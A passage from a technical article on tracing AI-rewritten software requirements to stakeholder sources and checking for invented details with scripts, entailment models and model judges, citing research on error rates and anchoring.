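The share can help a team compare two prompts on the same requirements if both results are split by the same rule. It is a poor measure for comparing different teams or documents. The same sentence would have scored 3 out of 10, or 30%, if the reviewer had counted "export" and "reports" separately, and 2 out of 8, or 25%, if the reviewer had merged the time limit and the row limit. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) likewise found that how a method splits claims affects the results of checking them.

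The share is an even worse basis for accepting a requirement, because it gives every element the same weight. If the sources support 19 of a rewrite's 20 elements, its share is 95%, but the remaining element could be the logging clause, the addition with the most serious possible consequences. Another rewrite might score only 50% because half of its elements are unsupported but harmless choices of file name and layout. A single serious invention is enough to send a rewrite back, however high the share is.

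Omissions don't affect the share, and they can be large. In *ReqGenX*, Ayon, Fahmi and colleagues (2026) used three models to split seven real requirements documents into single statements, with instructions to preserve qualifiers, conditions and bounds. An automatic score of how well the source supported each statement had medians between 0.96 and 0.99 out of 1. But the statements covered only 35.6% to 93.5% of the source text, depending on the document and model.

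A short passage of the source counted as covered if it closely resembled at least one statement, so the figures are approximate. Some of the loss was deliberate, because another model reviewed the statements and could remove those that seemed redundant, vague or of little use. Doing this to an answer log would be risky because it might well delete the most important sentence, such as "I'd have to check with Dana", which is vague and gives a developer nothing to build.

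The splitting also needed correction. The most common reason for the revisions that Ayon and colleagues recorded (30.4%) was that a statement still combined several claims. A team that lets a model draft the table should look for rows that contain "and" or combine a number with another claim.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) addresses omissions by supplementing the supported share with a measure of how many relevant facts a text includes, taking their importance into account. For a single requirement, a list of what the rewrite dropped is more useful than another percentage. The export rewrite dropped two details, and either omission could lead developers to build the wrong system.

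### Building the trace into the prompt

A model can supply sources while it writes instead of adding them afterwards. *REQINONE* (Zhu, Cordeiro and Sun, 2025) describes a system that does this when turning notes and meeting transcripts into a requirements specification. The system divides the job into summarizing the material, extracting requirements and classifying them. The extraction prompt has four parts: a role for the model, a definition of a requirement, a sentence pattern and an instruction headed "Trace to Source", which tells the model to give the source of each requirement and the reason for extracting it.

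Three software engineering experts rated five specifications on scales from 1 to 5 without knowing where each came from. The system produced three of them, one each with GPT-4o, a small Llama 3.1 model and a small DeepSeek-R1 model. GPT-4 wrote the fourth from a direct prompt, and an entry-level engineer wrote the fifth. All three of the system's specifications scored higher on traceability than the other two. For correctness, the experts rated five requirements from each specification. The GPT-4 version scored clearly lower than the system's GPT-4o and Llama versions because more of its requirements had no basis in the source text.

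Zhu and colleagues credit the "Trace to Source" part with reducing hallucinations. They may be right, but they didn't test the system without that part. The specifications being compared also differed in their sentence patterns and in the models and number of steps used to produce them, and any of these could explain the reduction. The advantage in traceability was almost guaranteed, since the other two specifications didn't clearly show their sources.

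A visible source doesn't guarantee a good requirement. The DeepSeek-R1 version got the best rating for traceability, but its requirements got the lowest ratings for quality overall. The sentence pattern may also cause problems, because it puts "shall" into every requirement. The original export request would then state a stronger obligation than its author may have intended, with a source beside it.

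*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that keeps links in the other direction, from tests to requirements. The system uses models to turn descriptions of programming problems into formal specifications in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A model first splits the description into atomic requirements, each expressing one testable property. It then writes tests for each requirement and records which requirement each test belongs to. When a test fails, the record shows which requirement is involved, and the model repairs only the matching clause of the specification.

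With Claude Opus 4.5, the full method scored 86.6% on a standard benchmark, compared with 59.0% for writing the specification directly. A reduced version, in which the model could write tests and revise but had neither the split requirements nor the feedback based on links, scored 73.8%. A smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, scored 50.3% with the full method and 29.3% when writing directly, but only 20.9% with the reduced version. These results are stronger evidence than the ratings for ReqInOne, but the reduced version removed both the splitting and the links, so their separate effects remain unknown.

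However, the links go back only as far as the atomic requirements, which a model wrote. The model is prompted to include edge cases, such as rules for breaking ties. If the task is to find the most frequent item in a list and the description doesn't mention ties, the model may invent a rule, and every test linked to that rule will then enforce it. Applied to the export function, the method would link the load test to "within 5 seconds" but would not trace that limit to a source.

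### Quotations that mislead

A model can also fill in the whole trace table, including the quotations, and current models copy text well. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of three tools on the same 102 articles about a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. Each tool had to produce a table with a row for each article, including a quotation and its page number. A script then searched the articles for the quotations.

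| Tool | Quotations that matched word for word | Passing mentions the tool treated as substantial |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 100 of 100 | 79% |
| Claude Code | 101 of 101 | 40% |
| NotebookLM | 94 of 101 | 77% |

The last column shows the more serious problem. Eighty-four of the articles mentioned the Spanish plume only in passing. The tools copied the words correctly but often treated these mentions as real discussions of the subject.

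Invented quotations still occur, but this may depend on how people use the model. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) reports that all 21 quotations sampled from a model's analysis of interviews were genuine, and contrasts this with another study, which implied that a model's quotations were fabricated. A reviewer or a script can easily catch invented quotations by searching the answer log for each one.

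A search can't show whether a genuine quotation supports the element next to it. For "within 5 seconds", a model might cite Lee's words "It mustn't hold people up", which are real and concern speed but contain no number. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of unsupported citations in the same set of AI-written answers ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the automatic checker. The true rate for requirements may not be at the lower end.

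Quotations can also come from the wrong speaker. In a longer text about the Spanish plume, NotebookLM attributed a sentence to an article when it came from a referee's comment on the manuscript. The same mistake can happen with an answer log because it contains the analyst's questions as well as the replies. A model could support a one-minute limit by quoting "an export takes a minute" from Question 4, and a search of the log would find those exact words. But they are the analyst's words, and Dana may never have agreed. The reviewer therefore has to check who said the quoted words, and then whether the element follows from them.

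## Checking support automatically and measuring the checker's errors

A person can check the nine elements of the export rewrite against the answer log in a few minutes. Two hundred requirements of the same length would contain about 1,800 elements, and few people could stay alert while checking that many. Software can do most of the comparing and leave the doubtful elements to a person. It makes sense to start with exact rules, which a short script can apply with very little computation, and then use entailment models, which test whether one text follows from another. Language models acting as judges come last because they can handle the hardest cases but are the least predictable.

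### Exact rules

Two rules cover most of what a script can settle:

1. Every quotation in the trace table must occur, character for character, in the source named beside it.
2. Every number with its unit, and every file format, must occur in a source cited for that element. Otherwise the script flags the element.

In the export rewrite, the second rule flags "CSV", "5 seconds" and "10,000 rows". It misses "authenticated", "monthly" and the logging clause because they contain no number or format. Another rule could flag every "shall" where the source has "should".

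The script has to look for the unit as well as the number. If Dana replies that the figures "are final at five", a search for the number alone would find "five" and pass the 5-second limit. The script also has to search only the stakeholders' own words, or it would accept a one-minute limit because of the wording of Question 4. It will flag a number if the stakeholder only answered "yes" to a question containing it. This is useful because someone should check how the analyst worded the question.

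The first rule can expose invented requirements as well as careless copying. In *Generative Goal Modeling*, GPT-4o extracted goals from 34 interviews about web applications and then listed the phrases behind each goal. When it was given a whole transcript, about 16% of those phrases were not in the transcript. When it was given only four speaker turns at a time, about 6% were missing. GPT-4o also looked for phrases to support goals that the interviewers had written themselves, again four turns at a time, and about 17% of those phrases were missing. When interviewers had added a goal from their own knowledge, the transcript contained nothing to quote, and the model probably made up a quotation. Current tools copy text more reliably, but the rule is so easy to apply that there is no reason to drop it.

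The second rule will raise false alarms. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a commercial fact-checking system that includes a similar comparison of numbers. On a large public benchmark, the comparison caught 29 unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. It ran after several models had scored each claim, so the easy cases had probably been settled. In requirements, a typical false alarm would be a flag on "within an hour", which was worked out from Dana's "final at five" and "by six". The calculation in the trace table lets a reviewer clear that flag in seconds.

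Rounding needs a stricter rule in requirements than in ordinary prose. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) reports that one model judge kept rejecting claims with rounded figures, so the researchers told it to allow small differences. That allowance was reasonable for sentences about statistics. But if a stakeholder mentions 9,600 rows and the rewrite has 10,000, the software has to handle a different number of rows, and the script should flag the change.

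### Entailment models

One text entails another when the second must be true if the first is. An element is supported only if stakeholder answers entail it. An entailment model is usually a fairly small language model trained to recognize this relation.

Its input is a source text, called the premise, and a statement to check, called the hypothesis. Its output is a score for each of three outcomes: the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, which is called neutral. The user sets a threshold and accepts only statements whose entailment scores reach it. The made-up scores below show how this works with a threshold of 0.9.

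| Premise | Hypothesis | Entails | Neutral | Contradicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the finance team needs to export reports, at month end. | Finance staff need to export reports. | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Accept |
| The same | The sales team needs to export reports. | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 | Flag as conflicting |
| An export mustn't hold people up. I'd have to check with Dana. | An export must finish within 5 seconds. | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.03 | Flag |

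With a threshold of 0.3, the 5-second limit would pass. The premises differ slightly from Lee's words because Answer 1 doesn't mention exports and makes sense only with its question. Someone has to combine the question and answer into one sentence without adding anything.

"Neutral" covers both narrowed and unsupported elements, and swapping the premise and the hypothesis doesn't separate them. A CSV file opens in Excel, and a 5-second export doesn't hold people up, so each detail implies the answer it is paired with. The difference is that Lee left the speed to Dana, and the test doesn't account for who decides.

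Swapping the texts helps find omissions. The usual test checks whether the original entails the rewrite, so it accepts "Finance staff can export reports" as a rewrite of "Only the finance team can export reports", even though "only" is missing. When the texts are swapped, the model should flag the pair because the rewrite doesn't entail the original.

*Lessons from the Use of Natural Language Inference (NLI) in Requirements Engineering* (Fazelnia, Koscinski and colleagues, 2024) reports results from using entailment tests, which researchers call natural language inference, on three tasks. The results are F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, the share of a model's positive results that are right. F1 averaged 83% for sorting requirements into categories such as security and usability, and was just over 80% for finding defects such as ambiguity. For finding conflicts between requirements,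 it was only 22% to 55%, depending on the project.

Of the three tasks, conflict detection is the most similar to comparing a rewrite with an answer, so the entailment model's weakest result is also the most relevant. The model still did better than ChatGPT, which scored 9% to 30%, but those scores came from a GPT-3.5 version and are weak evidence about current models.

Two of the lessons apply to an answer log. First, Fazelnia and colleagues got good results when they replaced a bare category name in the hypothesis with a full description, and an element such as "5 seconds" likewise needs to become a complete sentence. Second, their model compared two requirements at a time and missed conflicts that arise only among three. In one example, two requirements have the system send an email and a text message when it locks an account, and a third forbids texting anyone who has received the email.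 The one-hour limit for Dana's exports also depends on two statements together, so the premise must contain every passage that the trace table cites for an element. The researchers suggest combining requirements in this way but did not test it.

### Model judges

A model judge is a language model that follows written instructions to decide whether a source supports an element. Unlike an entailment model, it can apply a rule such as "only Dana can set the speed". *Generative Goal Modeling* describes its method as entailment, but the method prompts GPT-4o, so the results are better evidence about model judges than about entailment models.

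The researchers checked the links between goals and transcripts by hand and reported an accuracy of 98.7%. They found no basis for two of the model's goals. One was to save and read posts offline, which a stakeholder had mentioned only as something they couldn't do. The 98.7% accuracy is higher than the share of exact quotations because a goal can have a basis in the interview even if one of its phrases is slightly wrong.

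They then compared the model's goals with the interviewers' lists and found 173 matches. The model found 30 goals that the interviewers had missed, and 76 of the interviewers' goals had no match. The paper reports that the model matched 62.0% of the human goals, but 173 out of 249 is 69.5%. The lower figure comes from adding the model's 30 extra goals to the total.

The researchers attribute only two of the 76 unmatched goals to the interviewers alone. One interviewer had written "search songs by title", although the stakeholder searched by mood or keyword. The model seems to have overlooked most of the others. A missing match is therefore a reason to check the requirement again, but only weak evidence that somebody invented it. Depending on the setup, 2% to 5% of the model's goals came only from the interviewer's words. A stakeholder may have agreed to those, but someone has to check.

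Hobbs and Hinson recently tested general checkers on 29,320 claims from 11 collections. Each claim had a source document and a human label. The table shows results for two commercial models working alone and for the researchers' own system, which combines them with a third model. Balanced accuracy is the average of the first two columns.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
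|---|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 89.1% | 66.6% | 77.9% |
| Second model alone | 88.4% | 66.3% | 77.3% |
| Combined system | 81.9% | 77.2% | 79.5% |

The combined system's score matches the best published result for a single model, 79.45%, as Hobbs and Hinson, who sell the system, acknowledge. The system caught noticeably more unsupported claims but also rejected more supported ones, so its gain in balanced accuracy looks small. A team choosing a checker needs both rates, because their average doesn't show this trade-off.

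The system's largest advantage was on summaries of several sentences with a single wrong detail. It caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries in that collection, compared with 21 for the first model alone, partly because it checked one sentence at a time. This strength is useful for requirements, where an invented limit often appears among correct details.

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, found a different pattern. They planted errors in a long report and had eight models judge whether each cited web page supported the claim beside it. The judges rejected at least 86% of the planted errors, and nearly all of those that reversed a claim's meaning. But they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the claims that the pages did support. Those rates come from only about 115 supported claims. No judge was clearly better than the others,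 although the most expensive cost 49 times as much as the cheapest.

The high detection rate may not carry over to requirements. One planted error described a Taylor series as a finite sum, which a model can recognize as wrong without reading the source, whereas an unsupported detail such as "within 5 seconds" doesn't contradict general knowledge.

### How judges go wrong on requirements

A judge's most serious mistake is to accept a detail because it is reasonable. Most systems that handle financial data keep a log, so a judge may approve "shall log each export" although no source mentions it. The prompt can make this mistake more likely. Leung and colleagues rightly told their judges to give no credit for missing facts, but also told them to consider whether facts match or are "consistent" with the source. Limits of 5 seconds and 5 minutes are both consistent with "quickly", so a judge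 following that instruction could approve either.

A judge may also share the assumptions of the model that wrote the rewrite. If both treat a few seconds as the normal meaning of "quickly", the judge will not flag that detail. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* used judges from two model families to reduce this kind of bias. That is a sensible precaution, but models from different companies were trained on many of the same specifications and may produce the same common figure.

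Negation mainly causes errors in simpler checks. Suppose Lee adds, "We don't want the files emailed." A rewrite saying the system must email the files would pass a search for the words "files" and "emailed". Current judges usually detect a plain "not", as the planted errors showed. Words such as "only" and "unless" are easier to miss, and "I'd have to check with Dana" leaves the question unanswered without using a negative word.

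The text given to the judge also affects its accuracy. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested six models on claims in Japanese. Accuracy fell when the models had to find the relevant passage in longer or multiple sources. For all four open models, it also fell when the researchers added the surrounding question and response. This is a problem for an answer log, where a short answer may mean nothing without its question. A reasonable compromise is to give the judge only the cited answers and their questions, clearly labeled.

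The judge should also check how the parts of a statement fit together. The prompt in *FECT* (2025), a study of claims about customer-service calls, splits "Customer was annoyed about slow delivery" into four claims, the last of which is that the customer was annoyed specifically about the slow delivery. The same step would catch the error if a model took a limit Lee had set for managers' summaries and applied it to exports.

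An instruction for the export project could read:

> Decide whether the cited answers alone make the statement true. A question shows what an answer refers to, but it supports nothing unless the stakeholder agreed to it. Do not count a statement as supported because it is sensible, usual or compatible with the answers. Choose "supported" only if the statement must be true whenever the answers are. Choose "narrowed" if the statement makes a choice that the answers leave to whoever builds the system, "conflicting" if the answers rule the statement out, and "unsupported" in all other cases. Check each part of the statement and how the parts combine. Copy the words that decide the label.

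The next table compares how the three kinds of check would probably handle the export rewrite. These predictions are based on how the checks work, not on test results.

| Problem in the rewrite | Exact rules | Entailment model | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "within 5 seconds" | Flag it | Should flag it | Should flag it, but may accept it as a fair reading of "quickly" |
| "for up to 10,000 rows" | Flag it | Should flag it | Should flag it |
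| "CSV" | Flag it | Should flag it, without showing that it is only narrowed | Can mark it as narrowed |
| "log each export" | Miss it | Should flag it | May accept it as good practice |
| "authenticated" | Miss it | Could go either way | Could go either way |
| "monthly" | Miss it | May accept it | Can mark it as narrowed |
| The loss of "only" | Miss it | Finds it only with the texts swapped | Finds it only if the prompt asks about omissions |

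### Checking links between requirements in the car industry

In *TVR*, Niu, Pan and colleagues (2025) applied a model judge to real requirements from a car project. The stakeholder requirements described when a module should record a fault, for example after a message from another part of the car fails to arrive. The system requirements expressed the same conditions in a form close to code. Engineers had created 2,132 links between the two sets, and a manual review found that 219 were wrong.

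For each link, the system finds the most similar pairs that people have already checked and puts three valid and three invalid ones into the prompt. The model then decides whether the system requirement covers the message or signal in the stakeholder requirement.

| Checker | Overall accuracy | Wrong links caught |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every link | 89.7% | 0% |
| Claude 2 without examples | 90.6% | 2.5% |
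| Claude 3.5 Sonnet without examples | 79.6% | 44.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with similar examples | 98.9% | 93.1% |
| The same, with examples of other wordings only | 97.1% | 74.9% |

Claude 2 looks better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the first column of figures, but it approved almost everything, and accuracy is a poor guide when most links are right. Newer models would probably need less help, but examples helped these older ones enough that the method is worth copying. A team can keep its past decisions about supported and unsupported elements and show its judge the ones closest to each new case. The last row shows that this works less well for requirements phrased in an unfamiliar way.

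Many of the remaining errors occurred when a requirement mentioned a message as the condition for starting a check, and the model mistook it for the message being checked. When the system looked for missing links, 73 of its 502 suggestions were wrong, all for this reason. A number that occurs only in the analyst's question can mislead a judge in a similar way.

Niu and colleagues also compared the system with a simple measure of text similarity, which made 292 errors to the system's 24. The two had no errors in common, so different kinds of check can complement each other even when one is much weaker.

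However, the study's check was narrower than a test for invented detail, because its prompt limited the model to the message or signal in each requirement. A system requirement could cover the right message, contain an invented time limit, and still count as correctly linked.

### A validator without a language model

In some projects, every requirement must come from an existing collection. Ibrahim (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Hallucination-Free Requirements Reuse*, built a system for choosing requirements from two such collections, one with about 60 requirements for record-keeping software and one with about 20 for smart homes. Each collection is a network in which some requirements are mandatory, some are optional, and some belong to groups from which the user must choose exactly one or at least one.

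A language model reads a short description of the project and proposes requirements by their identifiers. The validator, an ordinary program, checks the proposal against the rules of the network. If the model picks two options where only one is allowed, the validator rejects the choice and the model tries again. In ten test projects, the validator found one violation, and the model corrected it.

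This system can't invent a requirement because it can only select from the collection, but its selections may still be wrong for the project. Ibrahim compared three selections with lists compiled by hand and reports F1 scores between 0.47 and 0.81 in the main text (the abstract gives a narrower range). For a small business, the system selected everything on the list, but only 31% of its selections were on the list. Ibrahim argues, correctly, that several selections can be legitimate, but a small business would still want to know why the system selected so many extra requirements.

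The approach works for reuse because somebody has written and approved every option in advance, which nobody can do for a new need. Dana's time limit isn't in any collection, and adding "5 seconds" to one would show only that the company permits that value. Fixed lists are still useful for parts of a new requirement. If the company has approved a list of user roles and file formats, a script can reject a role or format that isn't on it. A person then has to decide whether a listed role is the one the stakeholder meant.

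### Translating a formal statement back

Some teams turn requirements into formal statements, such as a line of code that must be true after a function runs. Stakeholders can't easily read these, and an entailment model may not handle them. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) uses a model to translate the formal statement back into plain language and compare the result with the original.

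The comparison goes clause by clause in both directions. A clause that appears only in the original was lost, and one that appears only in the back-translation was added. A model scores the match eight times, from −1 for a serious contradiction to 1 for a perfect match, and the system rejects a statement whose average is below 0.6. In one example, the original allowed a program to insert an item at any valid position in a list, but the formal version required the position to be lower than the list's length. The back-translation showed that this excluded adding an item at the end.

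The full system also runs tests on the code and can ask the user to choose between two versions. On 416 tasks, a fairly small model's first attempt was right 75.0% of the time, while 91.6% of the answers the full system returned were right. The number of correct answers rose only from 312 to 315. Most of the improvement came from the system returning no answer for 72 tasks. A requirements tool should also return no answer when a source is missing.

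The comparison of clauses is weak by itself. Liu and colleagues found that it scored a correct formal statement above an incorrect one about 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An entailment test in both directions reached about 61%, and the researchers found such tests too sensitive to phrasing. Models also had trouble with deliberately wrong statements, because they tended to produce something that looked valid. A model might similarly turn an unusual but genuine requirement, such as overnight exports, into a more common one.

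Back-translation helps only if the result is compared with the stakeholders' own words. For the export function, a model that hasn't seen the requirement could describe the load test as "A finance user downloads a 10,000-row report within 5 seconds." This matches the rewritten requirement, but neither figure appears in the answer log.

### What the error rates mean in practice

Suppose a team checks 200 elements, of which 20 are unsupported. Its checker catches 85% of the unsupported elements and clears 90% of the rest.

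| | Checker flags it | Checker clears it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported elements | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Other elements | 18 | 162 | 180 |
| Total | 35 | 165 | 200 |

Of the 35 flags, 17 (49%) are right. Reviewers who find that about half the flags are false alarms may conclude that the checker is broken, although it is working as described. Its overall accuracy is 89.5%, slightly below the 90% that a script could achieve by clearing everything, but that script would find none of the 20 inventions.

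The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common inventions are. If *p* is the share of unsupported elements, *c* the share of them that the checker catches and *f* the share of other elements that it flags by mistake, then:

share of flags that are right = *pc* ÷ (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If *p* is 1.8% or 10.3%, the shares from Korn and colleagues' two projects, about 13% or 49% of the same checker's flags would be correct. In the export rewrite, four of nine elements are unsupported, and in a whole document with that share, about 87% of flags would be correct. A careful rewriting prompt therefore lowers the share of correct flags, even though the checker itself hasn't changed, because it leaves fewer unsupported elements to find.

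The rates of 85% and 90% are assumptions. With the rates of the first model in Hobbs and Hinson's table, a team would catch about 13 of the 20 inventions and get 20 false alarms. With the combined system, it would catch 15 and get 33 false alarms. At the false-alarm rates that Leung and colleagues found, the checker would send a reviewer between 33 and 85 of the 180 other elements.

If the checker misses an invented detail, a team can waste weeks building a feature like the hourly export job, while a false alarm may take a minute to clear. That favors a strict checker, at least for elements that affect privacy or are hard to reverse. But Hobbs and Hinson warn that people learn to ignore a checker that raises false alarms, which limits how strict it can usefully be.

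Adding a second checker and reviewing everything that either one flags will reduce the misses. If two checkers with these rates made errors independently, both would miss fewer than one of the 20 inventions, but false alarms would rise from 18 to about 34. Two similar judges won't be independent, because both may accept the same plausible but invented log or time limit, so pairing a judge with an exact rule is better.

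### Measuring a checker with planted inventions

Published rates come from news summaries, research reports and car faults, so a team has to measure its checker on its own requirements. It can do so by adding inventions to rewrites that contain none:

1. Choose rewrites in which a person has found a source for every element.
2. Add one invention to each of about half of them, and keep a list of what was added.
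3. Run the checker without giving it the list.
4. Divide the number of planted inventions it flagged by the number planted. This gives the catch rate.
5. Divide the number of original elements it flagged by the total number of original elements. This gives the false-alarm rate.

The invented details that the team plants should cover all seven kinds from the checklist, because a checker that finds every number may miss every added permission. Leung and colleagues used 19 kinds of edit, and several suit requirements, such as a plausible invented detail, a wrong number, a reversed meaning and a statement that goes further than its source. The team should also plant a figure that appears only in one of the analyst's questions. For the export function, "within 8 seconds" is a useful test, while "within 8 milliseconds" is too easy to catch.

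*Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026) describes a similar test for summaries of bug reports. The researchers identified the sections of a report that received less attention and planted false details there. In a requirement, the equivalent might be a condition near the end of a long sentence.

A person has to confirm that each planted detail has no source, which was the difficulty with the control requirements in Korn and colleagues' study. If a planted detail does have a source, a checker that accepts it is right, but the test will count its answer as a miss.

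A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many inventions a checker catches. If it catches 34 of 40 planted inventions, the measured rate is 85%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 93%. With 170 out of 200, the range narrows to about 79% to 89%. The rates for each kind of detail will be rougher still, because each kind has fewer examples within the test. A team with 40 examples can therefore spot a checker that misses every invented permission, but can't rank two good checkers.

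Planted inventions may also be easier to catch than real ones, because a person or a script may add something slightly out of place, while a model adds details that fit the text. The team should therefore collect real inventions as reviewers find them and measure the catch rate on those separately. Some must come from reviewers who read whole rewrites, including elements the checker cleared. Otherwise the collection will contain only inventions the checker can already find.

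The examples used to improve the prompt should not appear in the final test. Hobbs and Hinson stopped changing their system before running it on the test claims, and a team can do the same with rewrites it has set aside. The team should repeat the test whenever it changes the prompt or the provider replaces the model.

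## Deciding on unsupported details with stakeholders and reviewers

A checker can flag "within 5 seconds" in the export rewrite, but someone still has to decide what to do with the figure. An analyst has five choices for a flagged element, and the right one depends mostly on whether anyone can settle the point now and how serious a mistake would be.

| Choice | When it fits | Export example |
|---|---|---|
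| Delete it | Nobody asked for the detail, or it is a design decision that developers can make | "authenticated" |
| Turn it into a question | Different answers would lead to noticeably different software | "monthly", which raises the question of exports in the middle of the month |
| Replace it with a placeholder | The requirement needs a value, and the person who can set it hasn't replied | "within 5 seconds" |
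| Keep it as a labeled assumption | Work can't continue without a value, and a wrong one would be cheap to correct | "as CSV" |
| Have it confirmed | Someone entitled to decide accepts the detail | "shall" |

The analyst can delete most small additions, because any that turn out to be needed can be added back later with a source. They should note each deletion in the trace table so that a later reviewer doesn't restore the detail by mistake.

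A labeled assumption needs an owner and a date, for example "as CSV [assumption; lead developer to confirm by March 20]". If no one has answered by March 20, CSV is still an assumption, and the owner has to ask again or remove it.

A NASA requirements checklist gives similar advice but puts more emphasis on estimates. It recommends marking few values "To Be Determined" and instead writing a best estimate marked "To Be Resolved", with the reasoning, the steps needed to settle it, the person responsible and a deadline. It also recommends confirming assumptions before baselining, which means approving a version that can then change only through a formal process.

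An estimate makes sense when an engineer has some basis for it, as with the size of next year's reports. A placeholder is safer for the time limit, because a model that writes "5 seconds" has no such basis and there would be nothing to put in the field for reasoning.

### Why a confirmed detail keeps the record of its origin

If Dana had read the rewrite and accepted 5 seconds, the team would need to log that the figure came from the model, because its origin affects how firmly they should hold to it. A designer who finds that an export takes 40 seconds has good reason to respect the limit if Dana set it, but should ask Dana again before building anything expensive if Dana only accepted it.

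The record also matters because a suggestion can change the answer. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) cites research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average, a weight of 0.3. At that weight, if Dana would have said 30 seconds unprompted, seeing "5 seconds" would change the answer to 22.5 seconds.

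Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect on 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates in view. The AI's estimates influenced their final answers nearly as much as their own first estimates did, and this influence was stronger under time pressure. In about 7% of cases, wrong AI advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgment. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

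The AI still improved the experts' accuracy overall, and giving equal weight to good independent advice is generally rational. But that AI had analyzed the same images as the experts. A model that suggests 5 seconds has no information about the finance team, so moving Dana's answer towards that figure makes it less accurate.

A team can also use the record to find related mistakes. If reviewers discover that the model has been adding row limits to many requirements, they can search for every accepted detail that came from the model and ask about those details again.

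*Enhancing Formal Software Specification with Artificial Intelligence* (Abu Nassar and Farchi, 2026) unintentionally shows how easily the record of who proposed a detail can be lost. In this IBM Research case study, an AI reviewed the description of a simulation of how knowledge spreads in an organization. It pointed out that one formula would be undefined at the start, when nobody had any knowledge, and suggested using a probability of 1 in that case. The human accepted, and the AI added the rule to a new version of the description without noting who had proposed it. Readers can trace the rule to the AI only because the paper prints the whole exchange.

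### The dispute over useful additions

That rule filled a gap, and many people welcome such additions. Abu Nassar and Farchi also valued extensions they hadn't requested, such as repeated random runs to make the results more stable, as long as they could validate the extensions in the specification. But they were their own stakeholders, so they could decide on each suggestion immediately.

Supporters argue that stakeholders often can't put their needs into words and that a model's guess may help. Mircea and colleagues found that 43% of revisions brought up something important but unstated, and 35% helped participants understand their own requirement.

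The clearest industrial evidence comes from *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, which presents LENS, a system that extracts stated and inferred requirements in separate steps. The researchers applied it to twelve interviews at eSentire, a cybersecurity company. The interviews lasted about an hour each and averaged three participants.

In the first step of LENS, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists the requirements that people explicitly stated. In the second, it infers further requirements from the interview, that list and a description of the company's software tools. For example, one interviewee wanted information about analysts' performance in one place, and LENS inferred two more requirements, automatic notes for one-on-one meetings and automatic analysis of recorded calls. LENS links every requirement to a passage in the interview. For each inferred requirement,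 it also explains which problem it would solve, how the company's tools could meet it and what the benefit would be.

Two company experts who were not authors independently rated 104 inferred requirements by how much time each would save over doing the task by hand.

| Rating | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or high saving | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Uncertain | 14.4% | 6.7% |
| No saving, or a loss of time | 12.5% | 16.4% |

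The average of the top row is 75%, which is high for ideas that nobody had voiced. The totals are similar, but the experts disagreed about individual requirements. Their agreement score was 0.54, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. In about half of their comments, they complained that the explanations lacked technical detail, and in 16% they pointed out that the proposed tool couldn't do the job.

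More importantly, the experts rated time savings, not whether the people in the interviews wanted the feature. A log of every export might save an auditor hours, but the finance team might still refuse it. The researchers don't claim otherwise, since they treat the inferred requirements only as ideas to discuss.

Critics worry that plausible suggestions replace what stakeholders would otherwise have said. If Lee reads a polished list that includes logging and automatic emails, Lee may discuss those features and never mention that accountants correct figures late in the day. Lee would then have approved every item on the list without anyone noticing the omission.

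Research on creative work gives this worry some support. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) reports two experiments comparing ways to develop ideas with a language model. People felt more ownership of the ideas when the model asked them questions than when it led the work. The paper also lists reduced diversity of ideas among the negative effects of working with such models.

Calling an idea a requirement can also change what designers produce. *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity* (2019) reports two experiments in which designers produced more practical but less original designs when they received a list of wishes presented as requirements. Listing an inferred wish under "Requirements" could therefore limit what designers consider, even if no stakeholder cares about it.

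None of these studies measured what stakeholders leave out of an interview after seeing a model's suggestions. Mircea and colleagues couldn't observe this either, because their participants wrote their own stories before the model revised them. Having participants write first is a good precaution, and it may partly explain why the additions did so little harm.

Listing stated and inferred requirements separately partly addresses both concerns. Supporters keep the inferred ideas, and critics can see which requirements came from a person. An analyst can also finish the list of stated requirements with the stakeholder before showing any inferred ones.

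However, the boundary between the lists isn't reliable. At the best of four randomness settings, LENS extracted 22 "stated" requirements with a precision of 73%, so about six were not stated requirements. Two-thirds of such errors came from remarks that a task was manual, which LENS treated as requests to automate it, although its prompt forbade this. In others, LENS turned a question about existing automation, ending in "right?", into a new requirement. The researchers chose the best setting using the same interviews, so precision on new interviews may be lower.

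The number of suggestions is another problem. LENS produced 104 inferred requirements and only about 16 that people had stated. Even if every requirement were labeled correctly, stakeholders could spend most of a meeting on the inferred ones. Separating inferred requirements from stated ones also doesn't help reviewers distinguish a need that a stakeholder remembers from a suggestion the stakeholder has come to like.

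### What happens when reviewers use a model

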